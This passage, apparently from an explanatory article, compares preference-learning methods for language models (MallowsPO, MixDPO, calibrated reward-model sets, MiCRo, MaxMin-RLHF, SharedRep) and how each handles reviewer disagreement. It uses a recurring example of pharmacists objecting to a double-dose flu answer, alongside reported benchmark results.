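The direction of the weighting is a bigger worry for safety. Even if the estimate correctly identifies the prompts on which reviewers disagree, the model learns least from those prompts in a short MallowsPO training run, so its behaviour on them changes little. If the starting model recommends the double dose, the pharmacists' votes do little to change that. A developer would do better to send such prompts to a specialist and correct the labels before training.

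A low weight does not reliably make a model cautious, because its effect can reverse in a long training run. If training uses all nine votes on B and C, the loss is lowest when w × g equals log(5/4), so halving the weight doubles the final preference for B. Chen and colleagues prove a general form of this result, showing that their method is equivalent to DPO with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model on high-dispersion prompts.

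The measured gains are modest. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 test prompts, an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for AI judges' bias toward long answers. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference copy of the model. Adding the dispersion weight to SimPO raised this rate from 50.0% to 51.9% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with an uncertainty of about 0.8 points on each figure. Adding it to DPO raised the rate from 42.6% to 43.1%. In both cases another reward model had picked the best and worst of five responses, so the training data contained no human disagreement. Chen and colleagues do not establish why their method does better or how much the dispersion estimate contributes.

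A more recent method learns the strength of preferences from the comparisons. In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) treat the constant inside g as a random quantity and learn its distribution during training. This reduces the influence of weak or ambiguous preferences without needing group labels. They report a gain of 11.2 points in overall performance for one 2.8-billion-parameter model. On the PRISM dataset, the method also improved the average result across demographic groups, with each group weighted equally. But the random strength is always positive, so it can represent differences in how strongly people prefer the same response, but not a split in which five people prefer B to C and four prefer C to B.

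### Learning from a choice among several responses

MallowsPO still learns from pairs. Tang and Feng extended the approach in October 2025 to reviewers who pick the best response from a set, or the best few in order. They use a Mallows model with a less familiar distance, the reverse major index, because it gives a simple formula for such choices:

P(choosing the response ranked i-th of m) = φ^(i − 1) / (1 + φ + … + φ^(m − 1))

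When the set contains every response in the central ranking, this gives the same probabilities as the ordinary Mallows model. When the set contains only two responses, the one placed higher in the central ranking wins 78% of the time at φ = 0.275, however far apart the two are in that ranking.

The distance used in this formula is the sum of penalties for each place where a response is immediately followed by one that the central ranking puts higher. With four responses, the penalty is 3 after first place, 2 after second and 1 after third. If the central ranking is ABCD, the pharmacists' ranking ACDB has a distance of 1, because only the final step from D to B is penalised. BACD, which only swaps the two best responses, has a distance of 3. Safety reviewers would want the pharmacists' ranking to have the larger distance, and a developer can achieve this by having them rank the riskiest response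 first. The pharmacists' distance is then 3 and the harmless swap's is 1.

Tang and Feng also smooth the training loss so that a comparison affects the model most when the model scores the two responses about equally. If the model already favours the rejected response by a gap of 4, the comparison has about one-fourteenth of the effect it has at a gap of 0. With DPO, it has about twice as much effect at a gap of 4 as at 0. The smoothing protects training from misclicks, but it would also weaken a pharmacist's correction of a mistake that the model makes with confidence.

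Tang and Feng tested the method on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A reward model ranked the responses, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the results.

| Training method | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% |
| SimPO | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% |
| Mallows, pairs | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
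| Mallows, best response | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |

Learning from the top two was best on the raw AlpacaEval measure and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. SimPO was better on the length-corrected AlpacaEval measure, so longer answers probably explain some of the gain. Turning the same top-two rankings into pairs for DPO gave much worse results than learning from them directly. Longer rankings didn't help consistently. With five responses, learning from the top four did slightly worse than learning from the top two on both AlpacaEval measures. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks are harder to judge and add noise.

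That choice is reasonable for general quality but risky for safety. Five of the flu reviewers would report A then B, and the pharmacists would report A then C. Their reports would still show the dispute over B and C, but not that the pharmacists consider B worse than whisky. This method also keeps the entropy estimate and gives more weight to prompts with low dispersion, so both objections to MallowsPO still apply.

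### Keeping more than one opinion

Other methods try to carry the disagreement itself into training. They need different records, and they preserve different things.

| Method | What the data must record | What survives training |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | The share of reviewers behind each choice | The size of each majority, as far as one score per response can express it |
| Calibrated set of reward models | The same shares | Conflicting orderings and their weights, though not necessarily those of real groups |
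| Mixture with routing | Pairs, plus a few that state what the user wants | Several kinds of preference and the prompts where each applies |
| MaxMin and SharedRep | Each reviewer's group | A reward model per group, but only one final language model |

A soft label replaces "B beats C" with "56% chose B". The loss for that pair is then lowest when B's score exceeds C's by log(5/4), or 0.22, where the model predicts 56%, whereas training on a hard majority label keeps widening the gap. Under the usual loss, a soft label has the same effect as training on each vote separately, so it produces the Borda order and the prediction errors shown earlier.

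In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) use soft labels to train a set of reward models. They call the set calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the split panel, a model with weight 5/9 that ranks ABCD and a model with weight 4/9 that ranks ACDB together match all six pairwise counts. No other weighted set of orderings does, so here the pairwise counts alone are enough to recover the two camps.

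As with mixture models, different combinations of camps can produce the same pair counts, so a calibrated set may describe camps that don't exist. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only to match the counts. They also point out that matching every pair count doesn't guarantee the right share of people for each favourite among three or more responses. Learning those shares requires reviewers to rank or choose from three or more responses at a time.

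Finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is NP-hard, so the method builds a set one model at a time. It fits the first model to the vote shares, fits the next to the remaining errors, and adjusts the weights after each addition. On four datasets, sets of two to four models often had a smaller squared error than any single model that always predicts the majority's choice. A single model that predicts percentages is a stronger baseline. On the split panel, always predicting the majority's choice has an average squared error of 0.066, compared with 0.016 for the Bradley–Terry percentages shown earlier and zero for the two-model set.

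Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove models that produce extreme rankings while losing only a limited amount of calibration. Removing them could be a mistake in safety work, because the proof defines "extreme" by disagreement with the population. The pharmacists' ranking passes this test when four of the nine reviewers hold it. If only one of the nine were a pharmacist, that ranking would disagree with a typical reviewer eight times as often as ABCD does, and the developer could discard it.

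Training on a calibrated set of reward models produces one language model for each reward model. A system can show the user several answers, let the user choose a model, or pick a model at random according to the weights. In the flu case, both models would prefer A. If A weren't available, random choice would give 56% of users the double-dose answer, which is hard to defend when the dispute is about a fact. Halpern and colleagues say that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer for highly contested or sensitive issues.

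*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models whose weights depend on the prompt. The paper proves that when people belong to groups with different preferences, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no amount of data removes. A second stage trains a router, a small network that sets the weights from a statement of what the user wants. With 50 training examples for each quality, average accuracy rose from 65.9% for a single reward model to 82.2% on one test, and from 76.3% to 78.3% on another.

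The "groups" in these tests were qualities such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy, and some of the user statements were synthetic. The method also has no reviewer identifiers and treats each pair as a fresh draw from the mixture, so the same pharmacist can be counted in one group when comparing B with C and in another when comparing B with D. Shen and colleagues warn that a component may learn harmful preferences. They recommend testing each one on safety data and switching off any that favour rejected responses. For the flu question, the safety data would need to include examples of hidden double doses.

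Group-wise methods start from known groups and fit a reward model to each. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, then trains one language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

choose the model that maximizes the smallest, over all groups, of (average reward for the group − penalty for drifting from the starting model)

This protects a minority from a majority's indifference, but it treats the minority's warning as a mere preference. Suppose the language model can write only B, C or D, and each group gives the response it considers safest a reward of 2, the next 1 and the last 0. Without the drift penalty, a model trained with MaxMin recommends C two-thirds of the time and B, the double dose, one-third of the time, which gives both groups an average reward of 4/3. If the pharmacists' reward for B were −10 instead of 0, the model would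 recommend the double dose 8% of the time.

The comparison between groups also depends on where each group's scale starts, which rankings can't determine. Adding 100 to all the pharmacists' rewards leaves their ranking unchanged, but then the other group is always worst off, so the model always recommends B. A developer who uses MaxMin therefore has to justify a common scale, for instance with severity ratings.

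Small groups are also a problem because a reward model trained on few comparisons is unreliable. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) addresses this by learning one set of features from everyone's data and separate weights on those features for each group. In the paper's test on film reviews, the majority wanted short text and the minority wanted text that was positive and short. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, its average score was 0.69 with shared features and 0.59 with MaxMin. On mathematics problems, shared features were better for minorities of 1% to 10%, but MaxMin was better at 15% and 20%.

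Mukherjee and colleagues simulated both groups with formulas and gave the method each group's membership. Sharing features makes sense when the groups agree on some things, as pharmacists and other reviewers do about whisky. It may help less if the minority relies on a feature that the majority's data barely reflect, such as the ingredients of a sachet.

### Does keeping disagreement make a model safer?

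Sana, Wu and Wells changed who was on the panel. Ali, Zhao and colleagues also tested different ways a developer could handle disagreement among the same people, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI-26 conference. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three people rating each response. People rated the same response differently in about 85% of cases.

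The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train seven models on each version. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | −0.146 |
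| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Part of the result may be due to the amount of data, because keeping everything leaves 5,475 toxicity ratings, while keeping only unanimous cases leaves roughly 260 responses. The amount of data can't easily explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting, since both give at most one rating per response. Averaging retains some of a minority's strong objection, which a majority vote discards. Three people using a five-point scale may also give three different ratings, leaving no majority.

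Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, so the experiment gives little reason to think that a model needs the full pattern of disagreement. It does give good reason not to discard disputed cases. The choice of method also mattered more than whether the model was trained on women's or men's ratings, which changed toxicity by 0.035. However, these results are for ratings rather than rankings, and a toxicity score wouldn't detect a polite response that advises a double dose.

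*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, August 2026) compared one reward model for everyone with separate models for different preferences. A program simulated 60 raters, 20 who favoured short answers, 20 who favoured detailed ones and 20 who favoured technical ones, and generated 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. The separate models raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

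The three groups were the same size, although Gopinadh and colleagues describe this as a majority dominating two minorities. The single model also did worse than random guessing between two responses, so some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Both reward models were simple logistic regressions on text features, and the researchers didn't train a language model with either. The simulation shows that a single model can serve groups unequally when their tastes in style conflict, but it doesn't test cases where only some raters recognize a dangerous response.
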